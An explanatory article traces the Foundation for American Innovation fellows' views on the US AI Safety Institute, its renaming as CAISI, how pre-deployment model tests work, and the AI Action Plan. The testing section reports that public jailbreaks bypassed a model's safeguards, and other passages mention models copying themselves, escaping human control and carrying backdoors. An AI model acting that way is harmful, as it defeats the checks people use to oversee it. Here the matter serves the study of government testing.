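# The Foundation for American Innovation on the US AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

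## The think tank and the government testing body

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a right-leaning technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C. Several of its fellows have written about a small federal office, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The office tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, sometimes before their developers release them. FAI's fellows have argued that the government should be able to do this testing, while opposing most AI regulation and much of what the Biden administration did in the name of AI safety. FAI has no connection with the similarly abbreviated Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which also writes about the office.

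### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and later went by the name Lincoln Network. At first it mostly hosted events that put people from Washington and people from the technology industry in the same room. It announced its present name on 25 April 2023. Graves and Johnson (2023), in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation*, explained that "network" no longer suited an organisation with its own policy researchers and a team building software. (In its annual report for 2022, the Foundation for American Innovation dated the change to the first quarter of 2023, slightly earlier.)

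In the same announcement, Graves and Johnson are optimistic about technology and worried about "rising digital authoritarianism abroad". They list government modernisation, research in breakthrough technologies and competition with China as the main subjects of study. Much of that concerns making the state work better rather than shrinking it. Similarly, in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2025), submitted to a House committee in February 2025, FAI's chief economist called robust federal science funding "indispensable" for American competitiveness. People with these interests have less reason than strict libertarians to object to a government laboratory as such.

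The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a tax-exempt nonprofit, names its major supporters but gives no amounts. Its list includes foundations long associated with conservative causes (Bradley, Sarah Scaife, Searle Freedom Trust), the Hewlett and Knight foundations, Arnold Ventures, the Walton Family Foundation, and two cryptocurrency foundations, Ethereum and Filecoin. The list names no AI developer, but it does not rule out money from the AI industry, because it ends with "many others" and includes the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from individual donors. Funders' own records sometimes give amounts. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* records a twelve-month grant of $200,000 for general support in September 2022.

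FAI also has what it calls an open voice policy, which lets staff hold their own views, endorse positions and disagree with one another in public, provided they stay within FAI's values and mission. FAI "generally does not take positions as an institution", so it seldom has an official view of AISI or CAISI. The articles, testimony and proposals come from individuals, two of whom matter most here.

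### Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball

Hammond joined first, as senior economist, before Lincoln Network became FAI in 2023. His brief included industrial policy, high-skilled immigration and the effect of AI on American institutions. He had been director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he worked on how social insurance can complement free markets. Before that, he was an economist for the Canadian government. He was FAI's chief economist by February 2025 and also its director of AI policy by August 2026, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond*. He also writes a newsletter, *Second Best*.

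Ball changed jobs often, so each of his articles needs to be identified by its date and the post he held at the time. Around January 2025 he was both a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and a non-resident fellow of FAI, according to the podcast From the New World. (The Federation of American Scientists' *Dean Ball* gives his FAI title as nonresident senior fellow.) Before turning to AI, he had worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute and at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He was already writing the newsletter *Hyperdimensional* by January 2025.

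In mid-April 2025 Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as senior policy adviser on AI and emerging technology, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. There he worked on the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, which President Trump announced on 23 July 2025. Accounts of his role in the plan largely agree. He describes himself in *Biography* as the "primary staff drafter", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) credits him with "a key role". The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), which is critical of him, also describes him as the plan's main drafter. He left the White House on 11 August 2025, MeriTalk reported, and FAI announced his return as a senior fellow that day.

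Ball then moved to industry. On 18 June 2026, Graves and Bodach (2026) told FAI's supporters in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* that he would start at OpenAI on 6 July. He stayed on at FAI as a non-resident senior fellow. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that his new team would work on OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance. He still held the job in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

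Dean Ball's move to OpenAI is relevant to his views on testing because OpenAI is one of the companies whose models the government tests. His main article on testing, *Kicking the Tires*, appeared in the online journal *Lawfare* on 5 May 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball*. He published it as an FAI fellow, about six weeks before the news of his move. While at FAI he also advised METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which both work on evaluating AI systems, so his interest in testing predates his move.

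### The US AI Safety Institute

*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich 2025) traces AISI to a bargain between the Biden White House and the leading AI companies. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at AISI from April 2024 to January 2025. In his account, the companies promised in 2023 to let outsiders test their newest models before release, and someone then had to design and run the tests. The tests were to look chiefly for dangers to national security: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves and operate on their own.

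The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI and during the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and standards, according to *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments for researchers, and work with similar institutes abroad, beginning with the British one (UK AISI). Elizabeth Kelly, who came from the White House, became director in February 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

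In March 2024 Congress allowed only "up to $10 million" for the institute in that year's spending bill. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* presents the sum as a down payment. *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024) names two senators from each party who had asked for the money. But *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) shows NIST's research budget falling from $890 million to $857 million that year, with the institute's share to come out of the lower figure. For the following year the administration asked Congress for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing at NIST, including the institute.

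Reich calls the starting budget "couch change" and says that Congress never authorised or funded AISI. He is right that no statute established the institute, but the claim about funding is too strong, given the line in the spending bill. He was about the fifth person hired, and Stanford kept paying his salary. There were 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat that summer.

On 29 August 2024 AISI signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. AISI and the companies would jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI, working with UK AISI, would also suggest safety improvements to the companies.

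### How a pre-deployment test works

The first published test under these agreements was of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024. AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and compared notes. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. The developer gives the evaluators access to the model for a limited period before release.
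2. Staff run trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read through the results, looking for faults in the set-up that hold the model back.
3. They fix those faults by changing the prompts or the software environment.
4. They run the full set of tests.
5. They share initial findings with the developer before the model goes on sale.
6. They review the results, correct any remaining bugs and write a report.

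Steps 2 and 3 take effort because a model can fail a task for mundane reasons. When the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model that December, it had trouble calling software tools and formatting its answers. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher. Evaluators have only the access period to learn how to get the best from a model, while users have months.

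Some of the tests are sets of questions, with answers that another model usually grades and a person checks. In others, experts watch the model work, or use prompts to try to get around its safeguards (a successful attempt is a "jailbreak"). The most elaborate tests are agent tasks, which run in a loop. The evaluators' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model writes its reasoning and proposes an action. The software carries out the action in a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model finishes or runs out of time.

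NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges (32.5%), while the best of the older models that AISI used for comparison solved 14 (35%). The evaluators measure uncertainty by the standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 passes out of 40 it is about seven percentage points, so a gap of one challenge does not show that either model is better. In biology, the model scored well below human experts on most question types, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences once AISI gave it specialist software. Public jailbreaks got past its safeguards in most cases.

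The two institutes state in the technical report that nobody should take the results as an indication of whether a model is safe or fit for release. They tested a few areas for a short time and spent far less on each task than it would cost to have a human do the same work, so the scores may understate what the model could do. The report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024.

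### Why AISI could neither compel access nor block a release

AISI saw models because the companies agreed to show them, as Congress had given it no power to demand access. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. AISI could not rely on its parent agency, NIST, for such power either, because NIST publishes voluntary guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that want to identify and handle AI risks. The legal analyst Thomas Leithauser told News From The States that "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations."

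A developer could therefore decline to hand over a model, or hand one over and release it whatever the tests found. As NIST described them, the memoranda provided for access, research and feedback, but not for approval by the institute. Some members of Congress wanted to give the institute a firmer legal footing. According to Brookings, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, promised in February 2025 to reintroduce a bill that would establish the body in statute. Such a law would have made the institute harder to abolish, but would not by itself have given it a veto over releases.

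Reich thinks it was easy to persuade the companies to agree to outside testing, because it let them say that they were not grading their own homework and might help them in court if something went badly wrong. One drawback he saw was that people could mistake AISI for an agency that certifies models as safe, which the staff were "always at pains" to deny. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn by the time he left in January 2025.

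Developers can end this kind of access whenever they want. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. The refusal caused concern inside the British government, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

### Timeline to December 2026

- 25 April 2023: Lincoln Network becomes the Foundation for American Innovation.
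- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: The Commerce Department announces AISI.
- 7 February 2024: Elizabeth Kelly becomes AISI's first director.
- March 2024: Congress allows AISI up to $10 million.
- May 2024: The U.S. Department of Commerce publishes a strategic vision for AISI as a summit on AI opens in Seoul.
- 29 August 2024: AISI signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
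- 19 November 2024: AISI and UK AISI publish their first joint test, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- Late November 2024: Ten governments, counting the EU as one, launch an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.
- 18 December 2024: AISI and UK AISI publish their test of OpenAI's o1.
- 5 February 2025: Kelly leaves AISI, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.
- Mid-April 2025: Ball joins the White House science office.
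- June 2025: AISI becomes CAISI, a change that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed.
- 23 July 2025: President Trump announces the AI Action Plan.
- 11 August 2025: Ball returns to FAI as a senior fellow.
- 5 May 2026: *Lawfare* publishes *Kicking the Tires*, on voluntary testing before release.
- 6 July 2026: Ball's start date at OpenAI; he remains a non-resident senior fellow of FAI.
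- September 2026: News breaks that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing.
- October 2026: Ball, lecturing at Harvard, urges his audience to reject the AI industry's assumption that machines will inevitably displace humans.

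## The case for watching frontier developers, 2023 to early 2025

FAI began its AI policy programme in April 2023, as Hammond recalls in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026). That July, four months before the Commerce Department announced AISI, he proposed a much stronger body to the White House science office. AISI received none of the powers he described in *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023). He wanted any organisation planning a training run above a certain size to register it in advance with a federal agency, which would oversee outside safety audits and tests. He thought the agency might also need the power to inspect companies' security, move sensitive research into secure facilities, and make rivals share safety information where competition law would otherwise stop them.

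Hammond acknowledged that whether such an agency makes sense depends on how soon one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He wrote that people who think AGI is distant will worry more about bias and discrimination, concerns that look small if it is close. He thought it was close, and cited a median forecast of 2032 from the prediction site Metaculus.

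### Compute thresholds

To pick out the few companies he was worried about, Hammond suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By his figures, Google's PaLM (the largest model of 2022) had taken 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's GPT-4 roughly 10²⁵. The threshold was therefore 40 times PaLM's compute and about ten times GPT-4's, high enough to exclude existing models. Training compute was also a practical measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test.

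President Biden used the same number in his executive order of October 2023. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to impose testing and reporting requirements on developers of models above the threshold. In *White House Policy on AI*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that December, Hammond (2023) called this use of the law possibly controversial but warranted. He contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which he saw as blanket regulation of the industry.

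He told the subcommittee that 10²⁶ was about two orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 had needed. By his own July figures, the difference was one order of magnitude, so the rule was likely to apply to new models sooner than his testimony suggested.

A bigger problem, which Hammond acknowledged, is that dangerous abilities do not always require large amounts of compute. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained on biological sequences and left the Commerce Secretary to update the criteria as needed. Without updates, a fixed threshold misses more and more capable models as developers learn to get more from the same compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written before Ball joined the White House, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models. Hammond targeted much the same companies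 but identified them by the size of their models.

### "Ninety-five theses on AI"

Hammond returned to the argument in *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), a list of short claims under ten headings, from the oversight of AI companies to the nature of biology. The list first appeared in his newsletter, and the Foundation for American Innovation republished it on its site.

In the opening theses, Hammond says that close monitoring of frontier models is in the national interest, and that a person can doubt most AI regulation and still want the leading developers watched. He says that compute thresholds, as a temporary measure, are "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". He thinks rules based on how people use AI often end up covering far more, even though they sound friendlier to markets.

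He argues that using the Defense Production Act is prudent even if AGI may not be near, because it has "option value" under deep uncertainty. Officials would already know who is building what if the danger arrived, and if it never did, the government would have collected some reports it did not need. He also argues that testing would not keep new companies out, because it costs little compared with a training run of $100 million or more.

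In the next group of theses, he explains why he would not go much further. He argues that AI is changing so quickly that a comprehensive law would probably regulate the wrong thing, and he expects old laws to hold back commercial use of AI more than new ones. He wants targeted regulation of AI, broad deregulation of most industries, and no patchwork of state AI safety rules.

These positions are compatible, but Hammond doesn't say what should replace the thresholds he calls temporary, or when. His two thresholds also don't cover the same models. In 2023 he had cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, which puts it above his dollar threshold, but it is well below his compute threshold.

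### The government's own use of AI

Hammond wanted more scrutiny of AI developers but less of civil servants who use AI. His reason, which he had given in his 2023 testimony, was that AI would let people ask far more of the government, and agencies that could not use AI themselves would fall behind. For example, software agents could file and appeal freedom-of-information requests until an agency could no longer keep up, and drug regulators who approve about 50 new molecules a year could face thousands.

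Biden's order had given each agency an AI governance board. In December 2023 Hammond thought it was too early to say whether the boards would speed things up or slow them down. He suggested that the government approve common AI services once on behalf of all agencies, as it already did for cloud computing, and leave agency officials to review only unusual systems.

By the time of the theses, he had concluded that extra layers of process, such as those in a directive from Biden's budget office, would raise the risk of "systemic government failure". The theses contain no evidence that the directive had slowed any agency, so the claim is best read as a forecast. It is not an objection to AISI, whose tests of commercial models added no step to agencies' software purchases.

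### Mowshowitz's response

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through all 95 theses. He agreed with 71, disagreed with 23 and could not decide on one. Some of the theses were close to plain facts or hedged with words like "may", so he estimated that he agreed with about 60% of the substantial ones.

He accepted the whole case for oversight and also wanted the government to be able to intervene. He would have preferred a new law or voluntary cooperation to the Defense Production Act, but he did not expect Congress to act. He thought critics were wrong to focus on the cost of testing, because a developer has more to fear from failing a test than from paying for one.

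Mowshowitz also defended compute thresholds on the ground that their mistakes are false alarms, in which someone uses a lot of compute badly and gets a weak model. That is too generous, because Hammond allowed in his testimony for the opposite mistake, a dangerous model that falls under the threshold.

They disagreed more about government. Mowshowitz rejected the claim about layers of process because he expected agencies with no AI policies to fail anyway, though he admitted he did not know the area well. He broadly agreed that states should hold back, but saw a case for California's proposed AI safety bill, SB 1047, because Congress was doing nothing.

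They also differed on the coming election. Hammond thought it "genuinely isn't obvious" whether Trump or Biden would be better for reducing extreme risks from AI. Mowshowitz favoured Biden because Biden had issued the executive order and Trump had promised to repeal it.

### What a voluntary institute could not supply

Trump repealed the order soon after taking office in January 2025. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, notes that AISI survived the repeal. Compulsory reporting under the order ended, which left the government with only AISI's testing by agreement.

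That left AISI unable to carry out much of Hammond's programme. He wanted the government to know about large training runs before they began, but AISI saw a model only when its developer chose to show it. He wanted every developer above the threshold covered, but AISI's August 2024 agreements were with only two companies. A developer with something to hide also has the most reason to decline to take part. AISI needed a company's permission to inspect its security or the models it kept for internal use.

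Voluntary testing still gave officials some expertise and an early look at some important models. AISI needed no agreement to test models that anyone can download. But Hammond's theses call for monitoring the whole frontier, and the two cooperating companies were only part of it.

### The 2024 bills

Committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills that year to give AISI a basis in law. Neither bill would have given it the powers Hammond had described.

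Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, in April with sponsors from both parties. The version she reported in December would have kept AISI's name and had the institute assess AI systems using public information and whatever companies volunteered. It would also have offered developers a separate voluntary programme for testing their models and protected confidential material from freedom-of-information requests. It would not have given the institute's director any new enforcement power.

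Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, had stricter limits. It would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, without "safety" in the name, and authorised $10 million for its first year. The centre could not have required companies to share data, and no federal, state or local agency could have used what a company did share to regulate that company.

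The last rule would probably encourage developers to share more, since regulators could not use the information against them. But if the centre learned from a company's data that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, regulators could not act on that information. Neither bill became law.

Two coalitions of companies and advocacy groups wrote to Congress in support. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) was among the 50 groups that signed the first letter, on 29 July. They argued, mostly on business grounds, that companies outside the technology industry cannot write their own tests and will adopt AI faster if AISI helps develop standards. The second letter, on 21 October, had more than 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked Congress to pass a final bill before the end of the year and specifically mentioned testing before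 release.

FAI did not sign either letter and is not among the 11 endorsers listed in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). This is weak evidence of its views, since FAI generally avoids taking institutional positions, and there is no sign that it opposed the bills.

### What FAI's fellows said about AISI

Hammond does not mention AISI in the theses or in his testimony five weeks after its launch, and no statement by him about the institute from before June 2025 is known. FAI also seems to have sent no comments on AISI's draft guidelines for preventing misuse of powerful models, although other think tanks did. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), for example, praised the draft and asked AISI to add a system for reporting incidents.

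In November 2024, Ball wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or an excuse for censorship, yet he thought a Republican administration would find it easier to concentrate on the major risks. In an interview the next month, he said that NIST had many supporters in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), which gives only his Mercatus affiliation.

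The institute soon looked likely to lose most of its staff. According to Meyer, Axios and Bloomberg reported on 19 February 2025 that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted people on probation, typically in their first year, and most of AISI's staff were in that group. Meyer quoted several advocates who objected, and Axios quoted former Commerce Department officials who also objected, but neither quoted anyone from FAI.

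Ball responded to the threat around March, when he thought it had already passed, with *On the US AI Safety Institute*, published in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*. He was then at Mercatus and a non-resident fellow of FAI. He wanted the administration to keep AISI and increase its funding. If it closed the institute, he wrote, it would have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere almost immediately, so he saw no point in closing it.

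In much of the essay, Ball addresses Republicans who thought AISI existed to make AI "woke". He blamed the Biden administration for using "AI safety" to mean everything from biased algorithms to human extinction. He said that AISI's staff mostly cared about catastrophic risks and that he knew of nothing they had published that fit the accusation. The tests of hacking and biology that AISI had published by then support him. But the suspicion had some basis, since Meyer counts bias against minorities among the worries that led governments to create such institutes.

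Ball answered those who dismissed the risks as science fiction by quoting the developers. OpenAI had just said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, and Anthropic expected that its next model might need stronger safeguards. Ball argued that sceptics now had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying. A sceptic could reply that companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that is also a reason to have a government laboratory check their claims.

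Ball saw AISI's lack of regulatory powers as an advantage because it removed most of his worries about how the institute might behave. The agency Hammond proposed in 2023 would have raised those worries again. Both men thought the government should understand frontier models, but at this stage Hammond was more willing to compel developers to cooperate.

Ball also hoped that AISI would eventually do more than look for catastrophic risks. He gave the example of a hospital that wants to use AI for its paperwork. Its regulator tells it only to do a good job and write a report about how, but neither knows what a good job would be. AISI could help by publishing free tools and guidelines for building tests of particular tasks, and perhaps by paying for some of the tests. Hospitals could then compare products, and regulators could write rules with measurable standards.

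One reader objected in the comments that an institute with a narrow remit is more likely to succeed. The reader wanted existing regulators to commission the tests for their own industries, except industries critical to national security.

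## The 2025 renaming and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025, about three months after Ball urged the administration to keep AISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would stay inside NIST but be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Ball had tried to dispel much the same suspicion among Republicans that spring, and the complaint described AISI poorly.

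Shortly before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a new name that would have kept the word "safety", citing two people familiar with the matter. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries.

### The old tasks and the new ones

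| Kind of work | AISI, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks to test for | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and operate alone | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
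| Standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Security guidelines and help with industry's voluntary standards |
| Other US agencies | A joint taskforce on national security testing | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Foreign AI systems | Not among its founding tasks | Comparisons with US systems, and searches for backdoors and foreign influence |
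| Foreign governments | Cooperation with similar institutes, beginning with UK AISI | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of international standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Outside researchers | Test environments | Not listed |

CAISI kept AISI's agreements and testing, and most of its new tasks concerned other countries. It was to assess how widely people use foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, which is closer to intelligence analysis than to product testing. It was also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An office can do this and still cooperate with foreign institutes, as AISI had, but Lutnick did not list cooperation among CAISI's tasks. AISI had already missed an AI summit in Paris earlier that year, according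 to Axios.

It is less clear what the department dropped. Its press statement did not mention authenticating AI-generated content or providing test environments, but staff may have continued that work. The statement's list of risks also omitted nuclear weapons and self-copying models, although "such as" left room for them. The word "demonstrable" could matter more, because testers can demonstrate that a model helps with hacking by watching it hack, but they may be unable to demonstrate that a model can escape human control until one has done so.

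### The argument over the name

The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) called Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick had promised both that standards would no longer limit innovators and that their systems would meet national security standards. In a second article a month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a real change of priorities. In his view, the old institute stood for public accountability and reducing long-term risks, while the new one put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

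Americans for Responsible Innovation took the opposite view and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", which it credited to support from lawmakers in both parties, industry and the public. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) falls between the two, reporting that the office would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities.

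The list of tasks supports the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation on testing, but Carvao is more accurate about the work around the tests, especially the change from cooperating with foreign governments to resisting their rules. Dropping "safety" from the name may also have helped the office survive, because many Republicans distrusted the word. Representative Obernolte had already left it out of the name in his 2024 bill.

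### What the White House assigned to CAISI

Seven weeks later CAISI received a much longer list of work. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it appears in sixteen different recommendations. CAISI was to lead three kinds of testing:

- Tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that understand cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.
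- Tests of adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, along with assessments of how US and foreign systems compare and how widely people use the foreign ones.
- Tests of Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, with the results published "as appropriate".

It was to share the rest of the work with other agencies:

- Building and updating national security tests with security agencies and research institutions.
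- Publishing guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and holding meetings with agencies and researchers at least twice a year.
- Research on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a particular output), on controlling AI systems and on making them resist attack, in a programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.
- A hackathon in which academics look for weaknesses in AI systems.
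- Collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
- Helping American developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees.
- Technical standards for high-security data centres.
- Advice on an intelligence community standard for AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is secure and reliable.
- A centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure.
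- Preparing incident response teams for failures of AI systems, and advising agencies' security officers.
- Recruiting leading AI researchers, as other agencies were also to do.

Nuclear weapons were back on the list of risks, and the control of AI systems appeared as a research subject. Checking for party talking points was a new kind of task, since none of AISI's founding tasks concerned the political content of a model's answers. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, called it "a great first step" in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). He also wanted the government to support people who retrain Chinese models to remove the propaganda and then release the retrained versions.

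Much of this relieved groups worried about AI risk. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed the emphasis on standards from CAISI, and Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* collects similar reactions from several advocacy groups. But Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute considered the plan a missed opportunity to discuss losing control of AI, and "at best a start".

The White House did not give CAISI a budget for these jobs or any new power over companies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan's main measures were only proposals and were limited to tools available to the federal government. President Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan to put some of them into effect.

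### Ball's part in the plan

On his last day in government, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself* that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, had asked him to join and lead the drafting of the AI Action Plan. He told Statecraft in *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that "I personally held the pen" for most of the process.

Ball explained that this mattered in an office with no budget or formal power because every agency comments on a draft, some of the comments conflict, and whoever is writing the draft decides between them. He gained influence in late May, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council and much of its AI work passed to Ball by default.

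Parts of the plan resemble what Ball had written that spring, before he took the job. He had wanted AISI to help hospitals and their regulators measure how well AI does particular tasks. The White House proposed measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, and said that regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. But the plan can't be read as a statement of Ball's own views, because other agencies shaped the text, more than 10,000 people and organisations had sent in suggestions, and Kratsios, Rubio and the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, signed it.

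### Hammond's submission of March 2025

FAI sent one of those suggestions, *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), on 14 March. Both it and FAI's July response to the finished plan are in the first person, and Hammond almost certainly wrote both. The July response calls the March submission "my" submission and describes monitoring the top AI companies as a long-standing primary recommendation, which it was for Hammond. The March submission also repeats his older proposal to approve AI services once for the whole government.

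In the submission, Hammond supported AISI by name, which he had not done in his 2024 theses, and backed its work on voluntary standards and national security tests. He asked the administration to have AISI test foreign models that anyone can download, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also wanted AISI to promote American exports by auditing the training code and data of American open models for backdoors, so that it could vouch for them to foreign buyers. Under his proposal, the 280 members of AISI's consortium would act as "de facto embassies" for systems built to American standards.

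Much of the rest went beyond a voluntary institute:

- A round-the-clock AI operations centre under the National Security Council would follow developments at the frontier. It would complement AISI's existing taskforce on national security testing.
- Officials would use the Defense Production Act to get current information from leading companies.
- AISI and the national laboratories would work with industry on tests of when a model becomes dangerous in biology, chemistry or nuclear matters, and publish a running record of the best scores.
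- Companies would again have to report to the government, under a revised version of a section of Biden's repealed executive order.

For that last proposal, Hammond replaced the compute threshold he had defended since 2023. Companies would have to report only on models that significantly advance the state of the art on the new tests. This would catch small models with dangerous abilities, but it would be harder to apply before training, when a company can estimate how much compute it will use but can only guess how the finished model will score. Hammond kept the old order's wording about companies that intend to build such models, so he still wanted early warning, but he did not explain how to apply a test score to a model that has not been built.

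The administration took up only some of this. It kept the institute, told it to test foreign systems and made it a partner in building national security tests. It also planned to promote American AI abroad through export packages assembled by industry, but gave CAISI no role in vouching for open models. The plan omits the operations centre, the public record of scores and the compulsory reports. It does mention the Defense Production Act, but as a source of money for manufacturing.

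### Two objections to "safety"

FAI published its response, *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, on 24 July 2025, the day after the plan came out. In it, Hammond calls the plan "a giant leap in the right direction". He had two complaints about what others had done in the name of safety, each with a different target.

The White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Hammond praised this as a way to restore public trust and return the framework to "actual risk management issues". In March he had complained that people confuse AI safety with "AI ethics", which he thought often meant making models repeat politically correct opinions.

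He has good reason to want catastrophic risks kept apart from disputes over bias, since testing whether an AI system will help with biological weapons has nothing to do with a company's diversity policy. His case is weaker on misinformation. In the same plan, the White House worried about fake AI-generated evidence in court and asked CAISI to look for foreign influence in AI systems. Both problems involve false or manipulative content, and a company managing its risks might reasonably want guidance on them.

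Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, raised a similar difficulty about climate. He was discussing a neighbouring provision, under which the government would buy models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Withers observed that a model advising on future weather trends has to draw on climate science, and that people disagree about what counts as bias. The changes to the framework had little effect on CAISI, whose tests of weapons and hacking do not depend on it.

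Hammond also objected to broad rules written out of alarm, which he thought would delay useful AI in medicine, manufacturing and government. He liked that the White House had taken risks seriously without letting "the potential downsides of AI dominate its vision". He contrasted this with Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, which he called "sclerotic".

Despite these complaints, he considered cyberattacks, biological threats and disruption of the labour market real dangers, and he warned readers not to let doubts about the most alarming scenarios distract from them. He supported CAISI's national security tests and research on controlling AI. He also faulted the White House for having no strategy to protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties from AI, which makes surveillance and censorship much cheaper.

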